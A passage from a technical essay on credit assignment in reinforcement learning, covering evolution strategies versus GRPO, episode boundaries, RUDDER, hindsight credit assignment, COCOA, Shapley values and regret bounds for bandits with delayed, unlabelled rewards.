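Hoy and colleagues also found that the two methods changed the model very differently. They trained it on the four tasks in turn, with 100 evolution-strategy updates per task. By the end, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO had. Their explanation is that the errors in directions that don't affect the task never cancel completely, so the weights drift in a random walk. After $T$ updates, the squared distance is about

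$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

With 4 billion weights, $N = 30$ and a step size of 0.00075, random drift alone would move the weights a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so drift accounts for almost all of the movement.

Drift that is harmless for one task can damage what the model learned elsewhere. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 updates per task, the model became clearly worse at the tasks it had learned first.

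Later work has reduced the computation that evolution strategies need, but hasn't settled how they compare with reinforcement learning. EGGROLL tests each random change in both directions on the same problems, so the difficulty of the problems cancels, much as luck cancels when a simulator replays the same coin flips. Kaya and Hashemi instead test each change once, which halves the number of runs per change, and subtract the average score of the other changes. Given 29 hours with each method, a 14-billion-weight model reached 52.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems with theirs and 44.7 percent with EGGROLL, but they didn't run GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

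All these comparisons with GRPO use single questions whose answers a program can check. Such questions suit whole-policy scoring well because one answer has no effect on the next.

### What trials assume

Comparing policies is fair only if each starts from the same situation, or from situations that are equally favourable on average. A simulator guarantees this because it can be reset. In the real world, someone has to put a fallen robot back on its feet, and some changes, such as a door locking permanently, cannot be undone.

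Comparing policies over trials also works only if nothing done in one trial affects the reward in another. Suppose the designer of the repeating key task cuts it into twelve-step trials but puts the boundary between the key and the door. Each trial then starts with a door, which the learner can unlock only if it took the key in the previous trial. If the learner alternates between the two policies, taking the key in one trial and leaving it in the next, it gets the 4 points whenever it leaves the key and nothing whenever it takes it. It concludes that leaving the key is better by 4 points, when taking it is actually better by 4 points.

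Natural episode boundaries can mislead in the same way. Demski warns against treating an animal's lifetime as an episode scored by its number of offspring. An animal that helps to raise its grandchildren may have more descendants but fewer offspring of its own, so helping would lower its score.

### Ever longer trials

Longer trials reduce the error from a badly placed boundary. If the learner runs each policy for $m$ cycles before switching, only the first door after each switch is credited to the wrong policy. The measured advantage of taking the key is then $4 - 8/m$ points per cycle, which is −4 for $m = 1$, 0 for $m = 2$, 3.2 for $m = 10$ and 3.92 for $m = 100$.

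As Demski describes it, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's Optimal Direct Policy Search extends this comparison to every policy that a computer program can express. The learner keeps adding programs, gives each one more trials and longer to run, and spends a growing share of its time on whichever has done best so far. It never models the environment and doesn't need anyone to mark where episodes begin and end. It assumes only that some program is the best policy and that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, so that the effects of earlier policies fade.

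Demski calls this algorithm "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI, although he accepts that it works under its assumptions. The algorithm learns nothing from a failed policy except that policy's score. If the best policy takes a program of 30 bits, there are about a billion candidates of that length, and the agent has to try each one several times. If the effects of earlier actions take a long time to fade, each trial must also be long.

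### A learner that sets its own evaluation points

An earlier design by Schmidhuber, from *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, does not assume that the environment repeats itself. The policy includes both the procedure for changing it and the decision about when to evaluate a change. At each evaluation, the learner compares its average reward since the change with its average over its whole life. If the recent average is lower, it undoes the change. Demski likens this to a person who responds to a rough period in life by losing all memory of it.

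The learner has to choose its evaluation points well. Suppose it has always left the key, averaging zero reward, and then starts taking it. If it evaluates this change after a single cycle, there is a 5 percent chance that unlucky flips will make taking the key look worse than leaving it, and the learner will undo the change. A longer evaluation period makes this less likely but also keeps bad changes in place for longer. For the design to work, good policies have to earn enough reward during the evaluation periods they set for the learner to keep them. Demski considers this real progress because the requirement is much weaker than requiring the world to be divided into episodes.

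His counterexample is an environment in which reward falls steadily with time. Take the repeating key task and subtract $t$ points at step $t$. The agent loses these points whatever it does, so taking the key is still worth exactly 4 more than leaving it. Suppose the learner leaves the key for its first 120 steps and then takes it for the next 120. Ignoring the coin flips, its average reward per step is

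$$-\frac{1 + 120}{2} = -60.5 \quad \text{before the change, and} \quad \frac{1}{3} - \frac{121 + 240}{2} \approx -180.2 \quad \text{after it.}$$

The average over all 240 steps is about −120.3. The recent average is lower, so the learner undoes a change that improved its policy. It also undoes every later improvement that is too small to outweigh the decline.

A slower decline only postpones the problem. If the environment subtracts $ct$ points instead of $t$, taking the key looks better than leaving it only while $c$ times the agent's age is below 2/3. With $c = 0.001$, that is the first 666 steps, or about 55 cycles. If rewards rise steadily instead, the learner keeps bad changes along with good ones.

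Demski notes that AIXI would have no trouble here, since it can learn the trend and allow for it. A learner without a model could cancel a steady trend by running the policies for four equal periods, in the order old, new, new, old. Both policies would then have the same average date. But the learner would have to know how long each policy's effects last, or it would credit some of them to the wrong policy.

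## Looking back to estimate which action made the difference

Comparing whole policies shows which one did better, but not which of its actions made it better. In the hindsight view, this is a causal question of whether the reward would still have come if the agent had acted differently. The agent never observes the answer but can estimate it, and has more information for the estimate once it knows which reward came.

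### The case for waiting

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) lists four weaknesses of the usual methods: noisy returns, critics misled by hidden states, traces and discounting that favour recent actions, and episodes that teach the agent only about the actions it took.

Hindsight could help with all four. Before it acts, an agent has to consider everything that might follow, and in the key task 1,024 different sequences of coin flips can follow the first choice. Afterwards it has to explain only what happened. If it received a reward of 4 at the door, it must have taken the key at step 1, regardless of the ten other actions that came later. The same reward also counts against leaving the key, even though the agent didn't leave it, because the agent could not have earned the reward without the key.

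A model that guesses a past action from a later outcome is also convenient to train, because the record contains the correct answer, the action the agent took. This fits Demski's claim that learning to act has to get its direction from prediction, except that here the prediction can go backwards, from outcome to action.

### RUDDER

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, keep the prediction running forwards but train it on finished episodes. Their method has four steps:

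1. Collect complete episodes and their returns.
2. Train a network with a memory to predict an episode's return from the history up to each step.
3. Give each step a new reward, equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. Train the agent on the new rewards with an ordinary method, such as Q-learning or a policy gradient.

If $h_t$ is the history up to and including step $t$, and $g$ is the network's prediction, the new reward is

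$$c_t = g(h_t) - g(h_{t-1})$$

The reward at the first step equals the network's full first prediction. In the key task, a correct network predicts 4 if the agent takes the key and 0 if it leaves the key behind, so an agent that takes the key receives the 4 points at step 1. Each coin flip still gives 1 or −1 at its own step, and the door gives nothing because the prediction doesn't change there. The agent can therefore judge its first choice from the first reward alone.

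The new rewards add up to the same return as the old ones, so the best policy stays the same. If the network's predictions are wrong, the method adds the remaining difference to the reward at the end of the episode, so poor predictions can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

With a correct network, these rewards carry the same information as the temporal-difference errors of a correct critic. RUDDER's advantage is that its network learns directly how the first action relates to the final total, while a one-step critic passes the door's value back one step per episode. The network can also use everything else in the record to explain that total. Suppose the agent sees how each coin lands and the network assumes that the total is the sum of each event's contribution. The network then has to estimate twelve numbers: a base level, the value of the key and the value of each flip.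 Twelve sufficiently different episodes determine them exactly, even with 5-point flips, where averaging needed 250. If the network treats all flips as the same kind of event, it has to estimate only three numbers. But if it doesn't receive the flip results, the flips remain noise and it loses this reduction in the number of episodes needed.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the same point with a watch repairer who wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. Delivery costs vary with the weather, which has nothing to do with the brand. A network trained on past deliveries can learn how much bad weather adds to the cost, and the repairer can then judge the brand from far fewer sales.

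However, the state at the door already shows whether the agent has the key, so a network could predict the return from that state and ignore step 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They avoid it by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps, in which the key appears only when the agent takes it.

One of the artificial tasks in *RUDDER* has a delayed reward in which only the first choice matters and later random events add noise. An earlier version of the paper, from 2018, reports average learning times over 100 trials for increasing delays. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER took about 3,500 episodes, learning from whole returns took about 10,900, and Q-learning took about 66,000. With a delay of 50 steps, RUDDER took about 3,900 and learning from whole returns took about 73,000. RUDDER therefore needed thousands of episodes, but the number hardly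 rose with the delay.

Adding RUDDER to PPO, the actor-critic method, raised the final score on 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered it on the other 23. The gains were much larger on four games that the researchers picked out because their rewards are delayed. The score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, where about 200 frames separate the reward from the first action related to it, and from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris. These scores are averages over only three training runs per game. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that the network performs poorly on extremely long sequences and can introduce misleading rewards.

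Later methods divide up the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share, and another that learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. A third fits the return using a random selection of steps each time, which takes less computation but is somewhat less accurate.

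### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues run the prediction backwards. Their model learns $h(a \mid s, s')$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached state $s'$. The method compares this with $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of the action before anyone knew what would follow. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s)}$$

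The right-hand side divides the chance of reaching $s'$ after action $a$ by the chance under the agent's usual behaviour. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference, a higher ratio means it made $s'$ more likely, and a lower one means it made $s'$ less likely. The method multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1. On average, these products sum to the action's advantage, excluding its immediate reward.

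Suppose the agent in the key task can't see the key until it reaches the door. The situation at step 5 then looks the same whatever the agent did at step 1, so the ratio is 1 and the coin flip gets a weight of zero. At the door, the agent sees the key and knows it must have taken it, so the ratio for taking the key is $1/0.5 = 2$ and the door's 4 points get a weight of +1. The ratio for leaving the key is 0, which gives a weight of −1. This removes all the noise in a case where one-step TD learning fails.

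Harutyunyan and colleagues tested hindsight credit assignment on three small problems and averaged their results over 100 runs. In one problem, the agent made a first choice, went through several steps in which it couldn't see the consequence, and then reached a good or bad ending. A critic that relied on its own estimates during those steps could not learn the task. Learning from whole returns worked but got worse as the researchers added noise to the rewards in between. Hindsight credit assignment performed best under this noise.

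In another problem, the agent walked along a chain and could take a shortcut to the end at any step. It lost 1 point per step and gained 1 point on arrival. When the agent rarely took the shortcut, ordinary methods had few examples to learn from. The hindsight method could also learn about the shortcut from episodes when the agent took the long way, and it changed its policy faster.

A second version of the method uses the return instead of a later state. It asks how likely the action was, given the total reward $z$, and credits the action the agent took with

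$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}\right) z$$

This works badly in the key task. If the agent takes the key and loses all ten flips, its return is −6. That return is 45 times as likely without the key, so the formula multiplies −6 by −22 and credits the key with 132 points. Such cases are rare and mostly balance out, but the credit for taking the key has a standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 3.2 for the plain return. The formula is also slightly biased here because it requires that every possible return could have followed either action, and an agent without the key can never score 14.

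### Counterfactual contribution analysis

The version based on states has a problem too. In the basic key task, the agent can see the key all the way to the door, so its state at step 5 shows what it did at step 1, and the ratio for taking the key is also 2. Every coin flip gets a weight of +1 for the action the agent took and −1 for the other. The method credits taking the key for a winning coin flip because the agent could not have reached the state "step 5 with the key" otherwise, even though it could have won the same flip without the key.

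Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) identified this failure in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proving that hindsight credit assignment gives the same updates as REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Any sufficiently detailed state representation has this effect because it contains some trace of almost every action.

Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis or COCOA, asks about the reward and not the state. The contribution of action $a$ to a reward $r$ is

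$$w(s, a, r) = \frac{p(a \mid s, r)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

where $p(a \mid s, r)$ is the probability that the agent took the action, given that it later received that reward. In the key task, an agent that received 4 points certainly took the key, so the coefficient is $1/0.5 - 1 = +1$ for taking it and $0/0.5 - 1 = -1$ for leaving it. An agent that received 1 or −1 from a coin flip is equally likely to have done either, so both coefficients are $0.5/0.5 - 1 = 0$. The table compares the two methods for an episode in which the agent took the key.

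| Reward | Weight by state: taking, leaving | Weight by reward: taking, leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, 1 or −1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Door, 4 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |

COCOA then changes the probability of every action, including those the agent didn't take:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) \sum_k w(s, a, r_k)\, r_k$$

With the single-weight policy from before, each episode with the key pushes $\theta$ up by 2, and each episode without it has no effect. The average is 1, which is the true slope. The agent needs 4 episodes before its estimate is twice the standard error, compared with 14 for the state-based version. It still needs only 4 episodes when there are 1,000 coin flips.

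Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a one-dimensional track with a key at one end, a door at the other and apples in between. On the longest track, of 100 steps, the treasure behind the door was worth 0.04 points and each apple was worth either 0.02 or 0.18, chosen at random. For an agent that picks every apple, the random apple values alone change the return by about 0.8, twenty times the value of the treasure. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while hindsight credit assignment barely improved on REINFORCE. With learned coefficients, COCOA still learned fastest, and its performance stayed fairly stable as the track grew from 20 to 100 steps, while the other methods got worse. These results are averages over 30 runs.

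How noisy the credit is depends on which rewards count as "the same reward". If the flips in the key task are worth 4 or −4, a reward of 4 no longer identifies the door, because an agent receives an average of six such rewards with the key and five without it. The coefficient for taking the key drops from 1 to 1/11 and applies to every 4-point flip as well. The credit is still correct on average, but it is noisy again. Performance fell in the same way when Meulemans and colleagues made the treasure worth as much as one kind of apple. They largely fixed this by describing each reward with learned features of the object that produced it. But if the description is too detailed, every action seems to contribute again.

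### Where the saving comes from

The figure of 4 episodes depends on the coefficients already being correct. Suppose the agent instead estimates them by counting how often each reward followed each action, then applies them to the same episodes. If it also uses its observed frequency of taking the key, its estimate of the advantage equals the average return with the key minus the overall average return. Plain averaging gives the same estimate, with the same noise.

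The saving therefore depends on the agent treating a small difference in the counts as chance when the true coefficient is zero. Meulemans and colleagues built this expectation into their network by making it easy for the network to output the agent's ordinary policy, which means no contribution. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) applies a test to simple frequency counts and gives credit only to the steps that pass, called "bookmarks". This helps when few actions matter, as in the key task, but if many actions each have a small effect, the test may discard real contributions along with the noise.

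Another way to remove luck is to estimate it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses what would have happened under a different action "with everything else remaining the same" by training a baseline that can use information from after the action. If the agent takes the key and the flips add up to 2, its return is 6. A baseline that uses the results of the flips predicts $2 + 2 = 4$, which leaves a credit of 2. The information from later events must not reveal whether the agent took the key, or the baseline will predict 6 and leave no credit.

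### Difference rewards and Shapley values

An older approach compares the outcome with what would have happened without a certain contribution. As *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains, researchers use it to divide a shared reward among the members of a team:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $G(z)$ is the team's reward and $G(z_{-i})$ is the reward it would have received if member $i$ had not acted. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to a pair of language models, a "thinker" and a "solver". The thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result the solver gets alone.

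The same calculation can apply to the steps of one agent. Suppose the agent can pick up one key at step 1 and another at step 2, and opening a door earns 4 points. If either key opens the door and the agent takes both, removing one doesn't change the reward, so each step has a difference reward of 0, even though the agent would have earned nothing with neither key. If the door needs both keys, removing either one loses all 4 points, so each step gets a credit of 4 and the credits add up to 8.

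The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit among actions so that the credits add up to the total reward. An action's Shapley value is the amount it raises the reward when actions are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose an agent picks up two keys and earns 4 points for opening a door. If either key is enough, the first one added contributes 4 points and the second contributes 0. If the door needs both, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 4. Each key comes first in one of the two possible orders, so picking up each key gets 2 points of credit in both cases.

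| The door opens with | Difference reward per step | Total | Shapley value per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either key | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both keys together | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) finds the same pattern for an agent's observations. In its example, an agent can choose correctly if it knows either its direction or its distance from the goal. The expected return is 4 with neither piece of information and 9 with one or both, so each piece gets a credit of 2.5.

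Shapley values add up correctly, but that doesn't make them a better guide to action than difference rewards. Suppose carrying each key subtracts 1 point. If either key opens the door, the agent should drop one, and if it needs both, it should keep both. The Shapley value is $2 - 1 = 1$ per key in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The difference rewards are −1 and 3 per key, respectively, which correctly show the effect of carrying one key while keeping the other. But when either key opens the door, an agent that acted on both scores of −1 at once would drop both keys and lose the 4 points.

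Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With $n$ steps there are $2^n$ combinations to evaluate, or 2,048 for the eleven actions before the door in the key task. SCAR, a method for language models that Zhang describes, treats parts of a chain of reasoning as players and evaluates only a sample of the combinations.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) calculates such credits by replaying an episode in a simulator with a different action and the same random events. It judges methods by five properties and finds that COCOA fully meets only one, giving no credit to actions without an effect. COCOA fails the requirement to give some credit to every action with an effect.

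For example, suppose an agent calls heads or tails on a hidden fair coin and wins 4 points if it is right. A win is equally likely to have followed either call, so COCOA's coefficient is zero. But if the agent called heads and won, replaying the episode with the coin on the same side shows that it would not have won by calling tails. The call caused the win in that episode, but that is no reason to call heads next time, so COCOA's zero is more useful for learning a policy.

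### Asking a language model which step went wrong

A person who reads the record of a failed attempt can often find the mistake without statistics, because they already know how keys and doors work. Zhang describes several methods in which a language model uses its general knowledge in the same way. In InT, the model proposes a change to one step of its reasoning and checks whether the change affects the outcome. SPRO removes each step of a solution in turn and estimates how much the chance of a correct answer falls. If it falls from 80 to 30 percent, the step gets a credit of 0.5. The SPRO paper reports 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO.

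HCAPO applies hindsight credit assignment more directly. After an attempt, it shows the language model the outcome and has it re-estimate how probable each action was. The language model replaces the trained hindsight model, but it has to process the record of the attempt a second time. In the *GraphHCA* comparison (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the second pass raised the time for assigning credit to about 10 seconds, the longest of any method tested.

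Zhu and colleagues found that some tasks don't need the second pass. If an attempt ends in success or failure and each action has a predictable effect, the hindsight ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability of eventual success from state $s$, and $s'$ is the state after the action. In a key task without coin flips, the chance of opening the door is 1/2 at the start and 1 after the agent takes the key, so the ratio is 2. COCOA subtracts 1 from this ratio, while RUDDER's credit is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. For tasks of this kind, the three methods rest on the same two numbers.

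GraphHCA estimates these numbers by combining many attempts at a task into one map in which identical situations become a single point. A failed attempt can then earn credit for reaching a situation from which other attempts succeeded. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the method raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO. Its largest lead over the best other method that scores individual steps was 4.7 points, which suggests that much of the gain over GRPO comes from scoring individual steps at all. GraphHCA needs repeated attempts at the same task and a way to recognise when two situations are the same.

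### Restoring a state

How far do these credits measure causes? Zhang gives a condition under which a comparison does. The evaluator returns to the same state before an action, runs one branch with the original action $a$ and another with an alternative $a'$, and compares the returns:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same restored state},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\right]$$

Here $q$ is the rule for choosing the alternative, and $\rho$ is the protocol for everything that follows: how the agent continues, when the attempt ends, how the evaluator scores it and how chance enters. If both branches follow the same protocol, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under that protocol.

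If each branch of the key task uses fresh coin flips, single comparisons vary around the true difference of 4 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Replaying the same flips in both branches removes this noise. Credit also depends on which alternative action is compared and on what the agent does next. If the agent's policy is then to walk past the door without trying it, taking the key is worth nothing.

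Restoring a state is difficult with language models. Feeding the same text back into a model may not reproduce its exact internal state, and it doesn't restore a website or database that the agent has altered. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much they differ on their own.

### When the record isn't enough

Without a restored state, a method has to work from records, and what it can infer depends on what they contain. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random. In one system the reward equals the first agent's choice, and in the other it equals the second's. Rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common in both systems, so it's impossible to tell from the rewards alone which agent matters. Recording the choices as well makes it possible,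 because the reward always matches one agent's choice but matches the other's only half the time.

Zhang's counterexample is harder to answer because its record includes the text history, the action and the reward. Suppose a hidden condition $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent takes the key when $Z = 1$ and leaves it when $Z = 0$. The recorded text never changes or mentions $Z$, and the reward is always 1. The table shows two worlds that would produce this record.

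| Hidden condition | Action and reward in the record | Other action, world A | Other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = 1$ | Takes the key, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Z = 0$ | Leaves the key, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, the door is locked when $Z = 1$ and open when $Z = 0$. Always taking the key earns 1 point every time, and always leaving it earns 1/2 on average, so taking it is worth +1/2. In world B, the door is always open, but an alarm goes off if the agent takes the key when $Z = 0$. Always taking the key earns 1/2 on average, and always leaving it earns 1, so taking it is worth −1/2. The two worlds differ only in the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take.

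More episodes don't help, because they only repeat the same two records. A network like RUDDER's would always predict a return of 1 and give neither action more credit. COCOA's coefficients would be zero. A language model might base its answer on the fact that keys usually help with doors, but it would have to give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be wrong in one. That answer may be right more often than not, but it relies on an assumption, drawn from ordinary doors, about which world is more likely, and the record doesn't confirm it. Zhang therefore classes learned critics and language-model judges as predictive or model-based substitutes for causal evidence unless someone has checked them against real interventions.

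### An agent that can't go back

An online agent can't restore an earlier state, but it might still learn something from experience despite the counterexample. The records in the counterexample are misleading because a hidden condition affected both the action and the reward. Zhang's requirements for learning causes from records exclude such cases. Given what the record contains, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out, and every action being compared must have some chance of being chosen.

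An agent can meet these requirements by making some of its choices at random and recording everything else that influenced them. An agent that takes the key at random half the time does this, which is why averaging works in the key task. If the agent in Zhang's example had chosen at random, it would have earned 1 point every time it took the key in world A, but only half the time in world B.

Some random choices will be bad, and together they reveal only an average effect over situations that the agent treats as alike. They can't show what the other action would have led to in one particular episode. To estimate that, the agent needs a model of how its world works, and the credit it assigns is only as reliable as the model. The same is true of a choice that comes up only once. If the door locks for good after the first visit, the agent has to base any credit on what it has learned about other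 doors.

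## How much more experience unlabelled reward demands

An agent that can't restore an earlier state has to make up for missing information with more experience. The averaging method can do this without learning to predict, so the main remaining problem in Demski's gradient gap is the extra experience needed. Theorists have calculated this amount for several cases, and it ranges from almost none to more attempts than any agent could make.

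### Regret

Most of these calculations start from the bandit problem, the gambler's repeated choice between slot machines, with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. Each action has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, write the learner's regret, its shortfall against always choosing the best action, as

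$$\mathfrak{R}_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average reward of action $a$, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages, and $a_t$ is the action in round $t$. The formula counts every reward the learner's actions generate, including those that arrive after the last round, so a delay doesn't count as a loss in itself.

In the repeating key task, an agent that takes the key half the time loses 2 points per cycle on average, so its regret after 100 cycles is 200. Its regret grows in proportion to time if it never learns. An agent whose regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ needs four times as many rounds to halve its average loss per round.

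### The price of missing counterfactuals

If the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions is of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$. If it sees only the reward of the action it took, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{TK}$. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, these are about 215 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

A rough argument explains both formulas. To detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two averages, a learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ observations of each. A learner that sees only its own rewards has to try all $K$ actions that often, and it loses $\Delta$ on each bad try, so it loses about $K/\Delta$ in total. It also loses at most $\Delta$ per round, so its total loss can't exceed $\Delta T$. The worst case is when these two limits are equal, at $\Delta = \sqrt{K/T}$, which gives a loss of $\sqrt{TK}$.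 A learner that sees every reward tests all the actions at once, so it needs only about $\ln K/\Delta^2$ rounds. The $\ln K$ allows for the greater chance that one of many bad actions looks good by luck.

The learner with partial feedback needs about $K/\ln K$ times as many rounds to reach the same average loss per round, or about 22 times as many with 100 actions but only about three times with two. Missing counterfactuals therefore add relatively little to the experience needed for a single choice like taking the key. They add much more when there are many alternatives and trying one gives no information about the others.

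### The price of delay and missing labels

Pike-Burke and colleagues make the bandit problem harder by adding a random delay to each reward. At the end of each round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive then, without knowing how many there are or which actions they came from. One of their examples is an advertiser who shows several adverts and later sees sales without knowing which advert led to each.

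Earlier researchers had solved the version with labels, in which each late reward arrives with the name of its action. If the average delay is $\bar\tau$ rounds, the delay adds regret of order $K\bar\tau$. With ten actions and an average delay of 50 rounds, the added regret is about 500, whether the learner plays for ten thousand rounds or a hundred million. The $\sqrt{TK}$ term rises from about 316 to about 31,600 over that range, so the added regret becomes negligible by comparison.

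Without labels, a learner that frequently switches actions can't tell which one earns more. Suppose one action earns 0.5 on average and the other 0.6. If the learner alternates between them and the delays vary enough, their rewards arrive mixed together, and each round brings about 0.55 on average. If the learner plays each action for 1,000 rounds at a time and the average delay is 50, only about 50 of the rewards in each block come from the block before. The blocks then average about 0.505 and 0.595 per round. Longer blocks reduce the mixing further.

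The algorithm that Pike-Burke and colleagues propose uses blocks that get longer as the comparison gets finer:

1. Play each remaining action in one long block.
2. Average all the rewards that arrived during that action's blocks so far, wherever they came from.
3. Drop any action whose average is below the best by more than a set tolerance, which starts at 1/2.
4. Halve the tolerance, lengthen the blocks and repeat.

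Some versions add a "bridge" between repetitions, during which the learner plays one remaining action and ignores the rewards that arrive. This keeps late rewards from the previous repetition out of the new averages.

If the learner knows the average delay and a moderate upper limit on the delay, its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT \ln K} + K\bar\tau$$

The second term is the same as with labels. If the learner knows only the average delay, that term grows by a factor of $\ln T$. The learner has to know something about the delay to choose blocks long enough for the rewards from the previous block to stop mattering. GPOMDP needs similar advance knowledge to set how fast its credit fades.

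Pike-Burke and colleagues tested the algorithm over 250,000 rounds on two actions that gave a reward 50 and 60 percent of the time. The ratio of its regret to that of an algorithm given labelled rewards settled at a constant, as the theory predicts, but the constant was above 1. When the delays varied widely, one version of the algorithm had only just dropped the worse action by the end.

*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) studies a setting that is harder still, because each reward can arrive in pieces over up to $d$ steps, as when a medicine improves a patient's health gradually. The extra regret is of order $Kd\ln T$ with lengthening blocks, and of order $Kd\sqrt{T/\ln T}$ with a simpler algorithm that uses blocks of one fixed length. Over a million rounds, the factor after $Kd$ is about 14 for the lengthening blocks and 269 for the fixed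 ones.

These results partly answer Demski's argument. A learner doesn't need labels if it can arrange its actions so that the rewards arriving at a given time nearly all have the same source. Pike-Burke and colleagues note that the problem "would be hopeless" for a passive learner that only watched the sums. The results also require each action's average reward to stay the same. When rewards can change arbitrarily over time, a delay multiplies the regret instead of adding to it, even with labels.

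### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, an action earns the same on average whatever came before it, so a learner can test an action by repeating it. This test can fail when an action's reward depends on earlier actions. Suppose an agent can either take a key or turn it, and earns 4 points for turning a key that it took one step earlier. If it takes keys for 1,000 steps and then turns for 1,000, it earns at most 4 points, on the first turn. It concludes that both actions are nearly worthless, although alternating between them would earn 4 points every two steps.

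The agent could instead run complete policies in blocks and treat each policy as one action. But if the key task has two options at each of the eleven steps before the door, there are 2,048 fixed sequences of choices. In the bandit formula, moving from $K = 2$ to $K = 2{,}048$ multiplies the regret by 32, and the agent needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to reach the same average loss. Ten of the eleven choices make no difference, but the algorithm cannot use this. If the door locks permanently, the agent still cannot compare the policies fairly.

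Results for delayed rewards in such environments therefore keep some of the labels. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies episodes whose costs arrive several episodes late, labelled with the episode they belong to. With $N$ episodes and a total delay of $D$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{N + D}$ if the costs follow a fixed distribution or the learner sees the cost of every action. For 10,000 episodes whose costs each arrive ten episodes late, this is about 3.3 times the regret without delay. If the costs can change arbitrarily and the learner sees only the costs of the actions it takes, the guarantee weakens to order $(N+D)^{2/3}$. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) removes some of the labels in a setting without episodes, but leaves the case with no labels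 to future work.

### One score for a whole attempt

Labels can also be missing because the agent gets only an outcome reward, which is a single score for the whole episode, instead of step rewards, which are separate scores for each of its $H$ steps. In the key task, step rewards would show the door's 4 points separately from the coin flips, so the agent could see the difference the key makes from two episodes, one with the key and one without. With only the total, it needs about ten episodes.

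Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the loss is moderate for an agent that learns offline from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\right)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the total for attempt $i$, and $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are its state and action at step $h$. The agent then fills in the estimated rewards on a second set of records and applies any offline method that needs step rewards. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the estimated rewards misjudge a policy's average return by at most about

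$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which has to be the true one. $C$ measures how well the records cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the records show it.

This result is surprising because $C$ compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose the records come from an agent that chooses at random between two options at each of the eleven steps, and the policy takes the key and then always picks the first option. Only one attempt in 2,048 follows the policy's exact sequence of actions. But in one attempt in four, the agent holds the key at step 5 and chooses the first option, so $C$ is only 4.

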